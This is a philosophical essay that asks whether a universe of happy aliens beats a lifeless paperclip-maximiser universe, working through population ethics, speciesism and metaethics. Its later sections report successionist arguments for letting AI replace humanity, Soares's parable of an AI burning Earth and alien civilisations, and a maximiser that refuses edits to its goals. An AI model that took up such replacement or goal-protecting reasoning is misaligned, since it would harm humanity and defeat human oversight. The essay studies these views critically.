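Narveson argued that people can break a duty only if there is someone they have failed. If the Joneses have no son, there is no boy they have failed to make happy, but if the Smiths knowingly have a child who will be miserable, that child exists and they could have prevented the misery. Parents can therefore have a duty not to create a miserable child but no duty to create a happy one. Philosophers call this the *procreation asymmetry*.

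Suppose we apply it strictly to the value of universes, so that bad lives count against a universe and good lives count for nothing. The aliens then score

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−50) = −5

per head, or −50 billion in all. The lifeless universe wins, and so does the paperclip universe. It would still win if only one alien in the ten billion were miserable, which is a lot to accept.

Many defenders of the asymmetry avoid this by treating it as a claim about reasons for action. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, holds that the suffering in a life gives us a reason that can require us not to create that life, while the happiness gives us a reason that can permit us to create it but never require us to. The survivor might then be permitted, but not required, to switch off the factory.

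Narveson compared happiness to promises. We ought to keep our promises, but that doesn't mean we ought to make as many as possible. Frick (2020) develops a theory along these lines in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*. He holds that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, and that we are mistaken to think of well-being as something to promote. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticise the theory in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* but consider it more plausible than earlier attempts.

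The comparison with promises is less convincing when we think about other planets. If we learned that the inhabitants of a distant planet had made and kept a trillion promises, we'd have no particular reason to be glad they had made so many, but many of us would be glad they had existed if we learned they had been happy. Happiness seems worth having in the universe in a way that kept promises are not, though someone who shares Narveson's intuition may not feel the difference.

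### Benatar and the uninhabited planets

Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, defends a more extreme asymmetry, which applies within each life and makes even a very happy life a harm to the one who lives it. His argument has four premises:

1. It is bad when somebody feels pain.
2. It is good when somebody feels pleasure.
3. It is good when there is no pain, whether or not anyone exists to be spared it.
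4. A lack of pleasure is bad only if somebody is missing out.

Suppose one happy alien's +50 consists of 60 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. On Benatar's view, if the alien never exists, the absence of the pain is better than its presence, but the absence of the pleasure is no worse than its presence, because nobody is deprived. Existing therefore has a disadvantage and no advantage, and this would be true even with 60 million units of pleasure. The strict asymmetry implies only that nine billion happy lives don't make the alien universe better, whereas Benatar's view implies that each of them is a harm if it contains any pain.

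Benatar supports the premises partly by pointing to other judgements they would explain. One is that we are rightly sad about people suffering far away but needn't be sad about the happy people who are absent from uninhabited planets, a case very close to the paperclip one. But this compares suffering that exists with happiness that doesn't. Absent happiness should be compared with absent suffering, and hardly anyone celebrates the lack of suffering on Mars. If our lack of sadness shows that absent happiness isn't bad, our failure to celebrate should show that absent suffering isn't good, which would cast doubt on the third premise.

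He also invents creatures called shmersons, who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears, and finds it bizarre to think the universe is worse because they don't exist. It does sound bizarre, but partly because the pleasure is silly. It is much less bizarre to think a universe is worse because it lacks creatures who would have spent centuries enjoying friendship and music.

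Benatar identifies the central disagreement by separating the claim that it is good for sentient beings to have pleasure from the claim that it is good that there be sentient beings who have it. He accepts only the first, but anyone who ranks the alien universe higher because of its happiness needs the second. Benatar discusses a reply by the philosopher David Boonin, who thinks that the absence of pleasure can be worse than its presence even when nobody is deprived, but that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse for some actual person. Benatar objects that this view would give us grounds for regretting empty planets. A totalist would agree that it does, and might add that regretting an empty planet doesn't oblige anyone to fill it.

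### Thresholds and averages

Some impersonal views set a higher bar than totalism. On a critical-level view, an extra life makes a universe better only if its well-being exceeds some fixed level α, usually above zero:

V = n × (w − α)

With a critical level of 30, the aliens score 40 − 30 = +10 per head, so their universe is better than the lifeless one. With a level of 45, they score −5, so the lifeless universe is better. The strict asymmetry also gives −5, but only because of the billion wretched lives. Without those lives, each remaining alien would add 5 with a critical level of 45 and nothing on the strict asymmetry.

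A high critical level avoids the original Repugnant Conclusion, since adding lives at +1 makes things worse. But it has its own ugly consequence, which Greaves calls the Sadistic Conclusion. With the level at 45, ten billion aliens at +44 would lower the value of a universe by 10 billion, while a hundred million aliens at −50 would lower it by only 9.5 billion. It would therefore be better to create the hundred million in misery than the ten billion who are glad to be alive. A low level such as 30 makes this less severe and also ranks the aliens above the paperclips.

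Averagists rank universes by average well-being alone. The aliens average +40, but the lifeless universe has no average, because zero divided by zero is undefined. An averagist who looks only at the future therefore can't compare the two.

Greaves notes, however, that the states of affairs in this field cover the whole of history. The humans who lived before the plague belong to both futures. Suppose there were a hundred billion of them, with an average of 20. Without the aliens the average stays at 20. With them it becomes

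(100 × 20 + 10 × 40) / 110 ≈ 21.8

and the alien universe is better. If the humans had averaged 60, the aliens would pull the average down to about 58.2 and make things worse. It is odd that the value of a civilisation should depend on how well medieval peasants lived on a planet it has never heard of.

In general, adding *n* aliens with an average of *w* to *N* past lives with an average of *h* changes the overall average by

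n × (w − h) / (N + n)

When N is much larger than n, the denominator hardly changes, and the rest is the critical-level formula with *h* as the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that average utilitarianism converges to a critical-level view in this way when the population our choices can't affect is large enough. If that population includes every animal that has ever lived, *h* could be very different from the human average, and it might be much easier or much harder for the aliens' welfare to exceed it.

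### Broome's neutral range

Broome finds Narveson's slogan very attractive. He calls the idea behind it the *intuition of neutrality*: adding a person whose well-being falls anywhere within a wide range makes the world neither better nor worse. Suppose this neutral range runs from 0 to 60, so that all nine billion happy aliens fall inside it.

"Neutral" can't mean "equally good". If adding an alien at +20 and adding the same alien at +50 were each exactly as good as adding nobody, they would be as good as each other. But +50 is better for the alien and worse for no one. Broome therefore tries a weaker reading, on which the universes with and without the alien are *incommensurate*, meaning that neither is better, nor are they equally good.

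This reading leads to another problem. Consider three outcomes for the survivor and a single alien:

| Outcome | Survivor | Alien |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Never exists |
| B | 40 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 30 |

C is better than B, because the same two individuals exist in both, and in C the alien gains more than the survivor loses and they end up equal. B isn't worse than A, because adding the alien is neutral. It follows that C isn't worse than A, because if A were better than C, it would also be better than B. Yet the move from A to C harms the survivor and adds only something neutral, which together should be a change for the worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can stop a harm from making the outcome worse, and he shows that it can also stop a benefit from making the outcome better.

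In the ten-billion example, greedy neutrality cancels out the badness of a billion wretched lives. Suppose one universe is better than another only if it scores higher at every critical level in the neutral range. At a level of 0 the aliens average +40 per head, and at 60 they average −20, so their universe is neither better nor worse than the lifeless one. The wretched lives would be plainly bad on their own, but they don't make the universe worse when nine billion supposedly neutral lives accompany them. Broome's example is global warming, which will kill huge numbers of people and also change how many are ever born. Greedy neutrality would probably make it neutral overall. Broome thinks this is absurd, so he gives up the intuition of neutrality and concludes that there can be at most one neutral level.

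Defenders of the intuition have two good replies. One is from Roberts (2025), who accepts in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that Broome's argument defeats the unrestricted intuition, but defends a restricted version. On this version, adding someone is neutral only if no other available outcome would be better for that individual. The alien has 10 in B but could have had 30 in C, so adding it in B isn't neutral, and Broome's argument lacks a premise it needs. The alien has the best life available to it in C, so adding it there is neutral, and the survivor's loss makes C worse than A, as the intuition demands.

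The drawback is that the comparison between A and B can depend on whether C is possible. If C became unavailable, adding the alien in B would be neutral again, even though A and B had not changed. Greaves describes this kind of dependence as a problem for related theories, but notes that some philosophers consider it a virtue.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, accepts that neutrality is greedy but denies that this is a fault. The intuition is only that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. This is weaker than the claim that the addition leaves the world's value exactly the same, so it doesn't guarantee that the addition won't cancel out the good or bad of other changes.

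Rabinowicz also points out that Broome's own theory has much the same problem. Broome believes in a single critical level but thinks it is vague where that level lies. If 30 and 45 are both acceptable ways of making it precise, the alien universe is better than the lifeless one at 30 and worse at 45, and there is no fact about which is better. That seems no easier to believe than incommensurateness. The greediness objection therefore doesn't give much reason to prefer Broome's theory to a neutral range, though it does show that we can't ignore the effects of our actions on population under either view.

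On Rabinowicz's account, two things can be incommensurate because it is permissible to prefer either. The survivor could then prefer the aliens or the paperclips without making a mistake. This is close to Narveson's view that the choice is a matter of taste, but Rabinowicz's account doesn't permit every preference, since nobody could reasonably prefer ten billion aliens with a welfare of −50 to an empty universe.

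Broome allows that part of the intuition may still hold as a claim about responsibility. A couple might do nothing wrong by not having a child, even if having one would make the world better. By the same reasoning, the survivor might do nothing wrong by leaving the factory on, even if the alien universe would be better.

### How the views rank the two futures

The table compares the alien universe with a lifeless one, or equally with a paperclip universe worth zero.

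| View | Score per alien | The alien universe is |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | +40 | Better |
| Critical level of 30 | +10 | Better |
| Critical level of 45 | −5 | Worse |
| Averagism, future lives only | +40, against no value at all | Not comparable |
| Averagism, past lives included | Depends on the past average | Better if past lives average below 40, worse if above |
| Necessitarianism | 0 | No better and no worse |
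| Neutral range from 0 to 60 | Between +40 and −20 | Neither better nor worse |
| Strict asymmetry | −5 | Worse |
| Benatar's asymmetry | Every life with any pain is a harm | Worse |

These results would be the same if the ship grew humans instead. The formulas use the number of lives and how well they go, and have no term for species. The person-affecting views depend on who exists in which outcome, and neither the humans nor the aliens would exist in the paperclip universe. Narveson used Martians to make his case, Benatar writes about sentient beings, and Roberts (2016), in *Modal Ethics*, uses "person" for anyone conscious, including many non-human animals.

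These views therefore can't justify caring about humanity's distant descendants but not about the aliens. If the paperclip universe is no worse because the aliens never existed to miss anything, then it is also no worse for lacking the people who would have filled a human-guided universe, since nearly all of them would have been born long after everyone now alive had died.

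## Whether it matters that the happy beings are not human

Many people would rather the galaxy went to humanity's distant descendants than to octopuses, however pleasant the octopuses were. Some philosophers defend this preference, and others call it a prejudice like racism. But nearly all their examples involve a choice between humans and something else, and neither the alien universe nor the paperclip universe contains humans.

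### Important to us

The best-known defence is by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argues in *The Human Prejudice* that nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe doesn't have one. Renaissance thinkers mostly believed that humans had a definite place in the scheme of things, whether splendid or, as Luther thought, wretched. Williams thinks people who now call humans insignificant specks make much the same mistake, since they assume there is a cosmic standard of importance and conclude that humans fall short of it.

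Even without a cosmic test of importance, humans can still be important to us, and Williams thinks a preference for humans need not express anything more than that. When we hear that there are people in a burning building, the fact that they are human is enough for us to send all the help we can, without first asking how clever or self-aware they are.

Critics call this speciesism. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer describes it as a bias that leads us to ignore or discount the interests of sentient animals merely because they aren't human, and he considers it similar in important respects to racism and sexism. He would instead give everyone's interests equal consideration, which doesn't make all lives equally valuable. In the 2023 Conversations with Tyler interview *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas*, he accepted that a rich human life may well contain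 more happiness than a cow's, but he won't discount pain because the animal feeling it is a cow.

Williams replies that racists who had to justify themselves rarely stopped at "he's black". They went on to make false claims about intelligence or character, whereas people who say "she's human" usually have nothing further in mind. He admits that this difference doesn't prove that preferring humans is innocent. He makes a better reply when he asks what the critics would value instead of being human. They usually propose properties such as self-awareness and rationality. If those properties matter because we esteem them, then being human can matter for the same reason. If the critics say it is simply better that the universe should contain them, they are again assuming a cosmic point of view.

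This is a good reply to someone who ranks creatures by their intelligence, but it is less effective when the subject is pain. A cow's pain is bad for the cow, and we can say so without appealing to a cosmic point of view. Williams regards sympathy for animals as part of a humane outlook. His argument makes room for loyalty to humans among our other concerns without discrediting them.

Williams also attacks the ideal observer, an imaginary figure who knows everything and cares about everyone equally, and whom some utilitarians treat as a model of good judgement. He thinks that taking on all the suffering in the world at once would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone really guided by it would annihilate the planet. Such an observer would presumably prefer the paperclips to ten billion aliens of whom one billion are wretched.

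Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu object that the observer would feel the world's happiness as well as its suffering. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by arguing that all that joy would be little consolation to anyone who felt all the torment. That may be true of any observer with a mind like ours. But a doctor can give equal weight to every patient's pain without feeling any of it, so imagining an observer who feels everything is a poor way to work out what an impartial judge would choose.

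### The benevolent visitors

Williams then imagines visitors from space. If they want to kill us, we defend ourselves, and he finds that case easy. In a harder case, the visitors are benevolent, reasonable and fairly good-looking, and have run peaceful societies far more successfully than we have. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

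Some humans would collaborate and others would resist. Williams compares the resisters to an ethnic group defending its identity against a larger group that wants to absorb it. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, which he thinks is an ethical concept we already have. We rarely need to spell it out, because no other animal on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

In the last version, the visitors know our history and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are removed. Williams argues that a person who has agreed to judge only by principles shared with the aliens might have to accept this conclusion, though he doesn't claim that wise aliens would reach it. Such a person couldn't be sure that any reluctance to accept it wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side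 are you on?"

Singer's answer, which Grau quotes, was "I'm on the side that does what is right". He thought it fanciful to suppose that a fair-minded judge could ever find our removal necessary, but said that if it were, we should reject the tribal instinct. In the 2023 interview, the host, Tyler Cowen, doubted that he knew a single utilitarian who would fight for the aliens, and Singer replied that he was one. Cowen then supposed that the aliens were happier than us but not necessarily wiser. Singer still took their side, saying that loyalty was fine for football but that here everything was at stake.

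Savulescu tried to avoid such a stark answer by allowing that self-interest could justify resistance. Grau replies that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether the resisters could be *morally* justified.

Singer is mainly judging which future would be better, while Williams is asking whom a human should side with. Someone resisting the aliens could agree that they would be happier on Earth than we are and still fight for her neighbours out of loyalty. But she can act on that loyalty only if there is someone to defend, and in our comparison the plague has already killed everyone she might have fought for.

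### What attachment to humanity protects

Some philosophers think humanity is worth preserving for its own sake. Johann Frick argued in 2017 that humanity has this kind of value, called final value, as do natural wonders and great works of art. This would explain how extinction could be bad even if we have no duty to create happy people. Someone who treasures a cathedral wants it to stay standing, but need not want as many cathedrals as possible.

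It is less clear what "humanity" refers to. Frick imagines humans continuing as separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware that any other existed. The species would survive, but he thinks much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns remarks in *'Humanity'* that this makes humanity look almost like a corporate entity, independent of the people who make it up.

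If humanity is partly a history that people hand down, biology may matter less than it seems. Suppose the aliens from the ship land on Earth, learn to read our books, and spend the next thousand years arguing about Shakespeare. They might have a better claim to be continuing something human than a colony of biological humans whom a machine raised without teaching them anything about the past.

Final value of this kind is also hard to limit to humanity. If a cathedral, a canyon and human history all deserve preservation, an octopus civilisation with its own music and ten thousand years of history presumably does too. The ship carries the last trace of its builders, so the survivor who switches off the factory would save their civilisation from extinction. Frick's argument therefore seems to favour the aliens over the paperclips, although he was writing about humans.

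Samuel Scheffler starts from what people are already attached to. In 2013 he asked readers to suppose that they would live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after they died. He expected that many people would then see little point in their work. He thinks that to value something is partly to want it to last. When humans die out, their singing, friendships, family celebrations and jokes will end too.

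If aliens came after us, some of these attachments would survive better than others, because they differ in how much they depend on our successors being human. A cancer researcher who learned that octopuses would inherit the Earth would have little reason to continue her research, because octopuses don't get human cancers. A mathematician might keep working, since somebody would be there to read the proof.

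These attachments also belong to particular people. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging our species are partial and arise from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will probably come to favour ending the species, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two. Such partial reasons are real, but after the plague the survivor is the only person left who has them.

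The AI researcher Nina Panickssery made a simpler case in 2025. She opposes replacing humanity with AI because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she doesn't think she needs a theory of value that ranks her relatives higher. She is comfortable with slow change, such as the evolution of humans from chimp-like ancestors, in which each generation came from the one before. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

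One reader objected that biology had also given him a preference for hurting people who oppose him, which he worked hard to suppress. Another thought the comparison unfair, because wanting to hurt people undermines our other goals and love of family usually doesn't. The second reader is right that an evolved preference can be worth keeping, but the fact that it evolved doesn't show this. Panickssery's case therefore depends on whether people still endorse the preference after thinking about the harm it does to others.

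### The case for being replaced

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues for the outcome that Panickssery fears. His main premise is that if we can give future generations a significantly better world at a comparatively small sacrifice to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it. He assumes we will soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose. Creatures designed to have good lives could make better use of the planet than we do. Shiller concludes that we should engineer our own extinction and leave them the Earth's resources.

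Panickssery could dispute the claim about how much humans would lose. Even if nobody died early and humans just stopped having children, she would count the end of her family line as an enormous loss. The argument also depends on adding up the welfare of different populations, so anyone who thinks that new happy lives don't make the world better doesn't have to accept it.

Matthew Barnett has accused people of speciesism for wanting to protect humanity from AI. He defines "human species preservationism" as the view that the survival of the species matters beyond the lives and preferences of the people now alive. He thinks this view implies that a civilisation of unaligned AIs could not be equally valuable, even in principle, and that this is a decent reason to reject it. Someone who held the view might delay a cure for ageing by a century, letting billions of people die, to cut the risk of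 human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save only 80 million of them in expectation, so the delay makes sense only to someone who also cares about the species or its future.

The charge is fair against anyone who thinks that non-human lives can't matter, but not against someone like Frick, who can treat humanity's survival as one valuable thing among others. If that survival is worth 100 units and human happiness is worth 400, an AI civilisation whose happiness is worth 600 is still better than the human one.

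According to *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Hans Moravec suggested in 1988 that replacing humans with AI could be desirable, and Marvin Minsky did so in 1994. The idea became the subject of a public quarrel in 2015, when Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of speciesism for disagreeing that we should let digital minds take over.

People who side with Page are now often called successionists. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", which the AI market researcher Dan Faggella organised in New York in September 2025. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Some guests hoped to merge with machines, and others were content for humans not to survive.

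Successionists do not all hold the impartial view and prefer happy aliens to paperclips, because their reasons for welcoming successors differ. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. Happy aliens would carry consciousness on very well, while a maximiser that feels nothing would let it die out. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, instead professes faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. A maximiser intelligent enough to rebuild a galaxy would seem to be a great success by that standard, whether or not anybody was happy.

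A researcher from a large AI company told Vox that human extinction didn't trouble him because AIs had been trained on human writing, so in some sense the human spirit would live on. By that test, a paperclip maximiser that had learned from our books would be a more suitable successor than octopuses that had not. Like other people, he believes a successor should be connected to us.

### When there are no humans to prefer

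Preferring one's own side, as the mother at the river does, doesn't imply that other lives are worth less. Suppose a woman donates a kidney to her brother, but he dies after the surgeon removes it and before he can receive it. The surgeon asks her whether to give the kidney to a stranger who needs one or throw it away. Her love for her brother gives her no reason to have it thrown away.

We can put this in a simple formula. Suppose a loyal human scores futures by

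L = k × W(humans) + c × W(others) + H

where W is total welfare, k and c are the weights she gives to humans and to everyone else, and H is the extra value she sees in humanity's survival, which is zero once humanity has gone. Let k be 10, c be 1 and H be 100 billion while humanity survives. A human-guided universe in which humans have 400 billion units of welfare scores 4,100 billion. The alien universe with the same total scores 400 billion, and the paperclip universe scores zero.

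So partiality can rank the human-guided universe far above the alien one, even if the aliens are several times happier. But this ranking reflects her loyalty to her own species, and an octopus equally loyal to octopuses would use the same formula with the species swapped. Raising k or H increases the value of the human-guided universe but doesn't change the value of the other two, which contain no humans. Whether the alien universe ranks above the paperclips depends only on whether c is above zero. Even if she cared about other beings only to break ties between futures equally good for humans, she would prefer the alien universe to the paperclips, because those two are equally good for humans.

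Even Panickssery, a firm defender of humanity, prefers other minds to nothing if humans have no chance of surviving. In her essay, she says she would understand people who thought human extinction was inevitable and were glad that other beings would at least continue. She also agrees that if extinction were nearly certain, it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor.

If the survivor wants someone to remember humanity, loyalty to the dead might add a small reason to switch the factory off. The factory will melt down every library and gravestone, while the travellers might keep some of them, though they might also have no interest in us.

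### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of *going extinct*, with whatever suffering and early death it involves, from the state of *being extinct* afterwards. People who call human extinction bad may be judging either one. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is, so it would not be bad at all if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered. On further-loss views, the absence of humans afterwards is another reason extinction is bad. Sidgwick held such a view, and thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of them condemn violent ways of bringing extinction about.

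The plague makes the process the same in the paperclip and alien universes, so the process can't affect how they rank. Their ranking depends on what people think is missing afterwards and whether aliens could supply it.

| What disappears with humans | Would the alien universe make up for it? |
|---|---|
| The happiness of future generations | Yes, if the aliens have as much of it |
| Beings who can act for moral reasons | Yes, if the aliens can |
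| Work left unfinished, such as a complete science | Largely, since others could finish it |
| Human songs, jokes and ceremonies | Only if the aliens find them and keep them up |
| The memory of people who have died | Only if the aliens learn about them |
| Humanity itself | No, unless aliens can take over its history |

A paperclip universe without minds makes up for none of these further losses. People who accept such losses disagree about how much the happy aliens would make up for them, but none of the losses is a reason to prefer the paperclips. People who hold an equivalence view can think the absence of humans is no loss at all. They still have to decide whether the aliens' happiness counts in favour of the aliens' universe, because a view about how bad human extinction is doesn't settle that.

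### Calling both universes equally bad

The human-presence view, on which a future has worth only if humans or their heirs are in it, implies that the alien and paperclip universes are equally worthless. Its defender has to claim that c is exactly zero, and so that ten billion lives full of friendship and music add nothing to a universe if the beings living them are neither human nor heirs of humans. Someone who believes only that humans matter more, or that humanity is irreplaceable, can still think the alien universe is better than the paperclip one.

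Person-affecting theories can't support this claim, since they treat future humans and aliens alike. Another possible argument is that nothing has value unless someone values it. The Vox reporter makes a version of this argument against the successionists, writing that value is "always value to someone" and that "we're valuable to us". But the aliens' lives would be valuable to the aliens. To exclude them, a defender of the claim would have to add that only human valuing counts, which is the claim that needed support.

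Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, come close to the human-presence view in their wording when they say that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value". But their reason is that humans are sentient, conscious and rational, which happy aliens could be too, and they want to pass humanity's value on to artificial heirs. They draw on Guy Kahane, who argues that if we are alone, the end of life on Earth might be the end of value in the universe. His condition leaves room for aliens to have value of their own. Singer doesn't think the size of the loss depends on whether we are alone. Asked about intelligent aliens too far away ever to reach us, he said human extinction would be "just the same loss" with or without them.

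None of these writers claims that happy aliens would be worth nothing. Williams can't claim it as a truth about the universe, since he denies that anything has absolute importance. Panickssery concedes that a definition of value that requires biological humans would be hard to justify. Even the belief that humans are God's special concern doesn't imply that other happy creatures are worthless, though a religious defender of the claim might say that God made the universe for us alone.

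The word "heirs" is also a problem. Bostrom has used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and Torres points out that this would include an AI that killed us all. By this definition, an intelligent paperclip maximiser built on Earth would be one of our heirs and the octopuses would not, so the paperclip universe would be better on the human-presence view. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill avoid this by counting only descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. But if the maximiser is excluded because it lacks that status, it is hard to see why beings who have it should count for nothing because their ancestors came from another planet.

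## By whose standard one universe is better

A paperclip maximiser would rank the paperclip universe first. It might rank the human-guided universe second, though far below the first, because people use some paperclips. It would probably rank the alien universe last, level with a universe of bare rock. The machine could hold this ranking without any false beliefs about physics or psychology, and could even predict exactly how much the aliens would have enjoyed their lives. So if its ranking is wrong, the reason isn't ignorance of the ordinary facts.

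### Three replies to the maximiser

Moral realists think that some things are better than others whatever anybody thinks about them. A realist can still hold that only conscious lives have value, so that a sunset nobody sees has none, and that an octopus's joy would be good even if every mind in the universe thought it worthless. On this view, the paperclip maximiser is mistaken about value, just as someone who thought 9 was prime would be mistaken about arithmetic.

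A maximiser might not care that it is mistaken. Externalists think a person can accept a moral truth without being motivated by it, and on this view a maximiser could agree that paperclips are worthless and keep making them. Internalists think a sincere moral belief always brings some motivation. If they are right, a maximiser would refuse to study ethics if it expected to make fewer paperclips afterwards, for the same reason that it won't let anyone edit its goals.

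Relativists reply that "better" is like "to the left of", which means nothing until someone specifies a point of view. On this view, the paperclip universe is better relative to the machine and worse relative to most humans, and neither is mistaken. The philosopher Sharon Street defends a careful version of this idea, in which an individual's own values, together with the facts, determine what is valuable for that individual. A perfectly consistent paperclip maximiser would then have every reason to make paperclips.

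Yudkowsky's view is harder to classify because he agrees with the relativists that nothing outside minds explains why we value what we do, but he thinks the word "better" refers to a particular standard, roughly what humans would endorse on reflection. The maximiser ranks universes by a different standard, so on his view it doesn't disagree with us about which universe is better.

### Right as a fixed question

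In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky starts with the example of a switch that would stop a train before it hits a child. If someone should flip the switch, they should also pull the string that flips it and press the button that pulls the string. Anyone who keeps asking why eventually reaches the child's survival, which most people value for its own sake. Yudkowsky thinks a mind marks certain outcomes as good, then marks whatever leads to them as good too, and that "should" is how this kind of planning feels from the inside.

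Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that the marks are illusions. Suppose people automatically saw every group of objects as having one of five tints, depending on the remainder when the number of objects is divided by five. A group of seventeen pebbles would have the tint for two. Nobody could scrape the tint off a pebble, but the group would still have it, and anyone who said it had the tint for three would be wrong. On his account, rightness is the result of a much longer calculation that covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much more. The calculation also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them, so our present opinions only approximate the result.

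The difference from relativism is easier to see in symbols:

- better(v, A, B) means that universe A ranks above universe B by the standard of valuer v.
- better_H(A, B) means that A ranks above B by the fixed standard H.

A relativist uses the first, which means nothing until v is filled in, while Yudkowsky uses the second. H contains questions about A and B, such as whether anyone in them is happy, but none of them is about what humans currently want.

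Yudkowsky tests this with an imaginary pill that would make him want to kill people. Killing would still be wrong after he took the pill, even though he might then do it. Likewise, a pill that made everyone love paperclips would make them prefer the paperclip universe without making that universe any better.

The maximiser, then, has correctly answered a question about paperclips, but not the question of which universe is better. Yudkowsky accepts that no argument would persuade the machine, because not every possible mind is open to moral argument. He once hoped to find a morality outside humanity, but gave up partly because he saw no reason to obey it if it told him to hurt children. Soares similarly argues that if a pile of sand on a distant planet happened to spell out a set of values in Morse code, nobody who found it would have a reason to adopt them.

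Humans' *extrapolated volition* is what they would want on reflection, if they knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wished they were. For a whole species, the proposal relies on the wishes that agree with one another after this reflection.

Extrapolation could greatly change how much we value the aliens. According to GreaterWrong, an alien civilisation might at first look so bizarre that we'd see almost nothing in it we knew how to value, but with enough understanding we might value it as highly as our own. For example, members of an alien species might greet their friends by biting off one of their fingers. A human visitor would see this as mutilation, but she might change her mind on learning that the bite doesn't hurt, the finger grows back by morning, and the friend keeps the severed finger for life.

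### Why human values favour the happy aliens

Yudkowsky calls value judged from this more welcoming standpoint *cosmopolitan value*. Soares argues that calling it a human value is not contradictory, even though the idea is to look beyond humans.

He first says that cosmopolitanism is a particular concern with definite content, not an average of what all minds want. Someone with this concern will be glad to hear that friendly, sentient aliens are about to settle a galaxy, and sorry to hear that a paperclip machine is about to.

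This concern exists in our minds but extends beyond us, just as a citizen's opposition to nationalism is her own opinion but concerns people abroad. It also doesn't depend on getting anything back. Soares thinks we could be fond even of imaginary ant-people who would happily murder us and lay eggs in our corpses, and who trade with us only because we are too well defended.

Finally, you can care about other beings without considering their values equally good. Suppose the ant-people are about to wipe out the Fuzzies, small creatures who can't defend themselves. A cosmopolitan cares about the welfare of both, but has no reason to care less about the Fuzzies as a compromise with the ant-people, who don't care about them at all.

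Combined with the human-values view, this gives an argument for preferring the alien universe. If humans, on reflection, value the happiness of other creatures, including ones they'll never meet, then the alien universe is better by the human standard, because it contains a lot of what humans value and the paperclip universe contains none of it.

The prediction about reflection is the doubtful premise. Humans have often come to care about people they once despised, but they haven't done nearly as well with other species. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill note in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year. Still, people need very little concern for other species to prefer happy non-human minds to paperclips. People who eat factory-farmed pork may give a pig's contentment far too little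 weight, but few of them would say that a contented pig is no better than a box of paperclips.

### The cosmic paradox of tolerance

It is harder for a tolerant person to accept beings that tolerate nobody else. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most possible minds don't share cosmopolitan values. If one gained control of the future first, it would probably use up the resources that every other kind of civilisation needed. People who want a strange and varied future therefore can't hand absolute power to just any strange mind, a problem Yudkowsky and Soares call "a cosmic paradox of tolerance". They add that a mature civilisation might one day choose to include some minds that care nothing for variety or sentience, as long as those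 minds couldn't kill their neighbours.

In a 2023 parable reprinted there, Soares responds to people who expect an AI's goals to be too complicated to end in anything like paperclips. One engineer finds this reassuring because he values complexity. The AI then burns the Earth and several young alien civilisations for fuel, and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. No two puppets speak the same lines, but nobody is watching, and the AI has long since dismantled itself. The shows are as pointless as paperclips, so if a universe of happy non-human minds is good, its complexity isn't what makes it good.

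The paradox is mainly an argument about power, and we can't use it to judge how good a future is once someone has won. A species of contented lizards might take every star within reach and leave no room for anyone else. That would be intolerant, but the lizards would still be happy. The argument applies more directly to the survivor's choice. If the survivor left the factory on out of respect for its goal, it would melt down the ship, and none of the aliens would ever have goals of their own.

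### If nobody cared about the aliens

Suppose a drug in the water made every human permanently indifferent to alien suffering. On the crudest relativism, where "bad" just means "disliked by the speaker", people could then truthfully say that alien suffering no longer mattered. On Yudkowsky's account it would matter as much as before, because the drug changes people without changing H. Similarly, the alien universe can still be better by human standards after the plague has left no humans to apply them, just as a plank can still be longer than a metre after every metre rule has been destroyed.

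Many people will object that an alien's agony is bad because it hurts the alien, regardless of what humans approve of. Yudkowsky can agree. By the standard H, agony is bad because of what it is like for the one in agony. Facts about human brains explain why humans came to use H, but they aren't part of what makes agony bad by that standard. This is a good reply, and it makes the human-values view much less self-centred than its name suggests.

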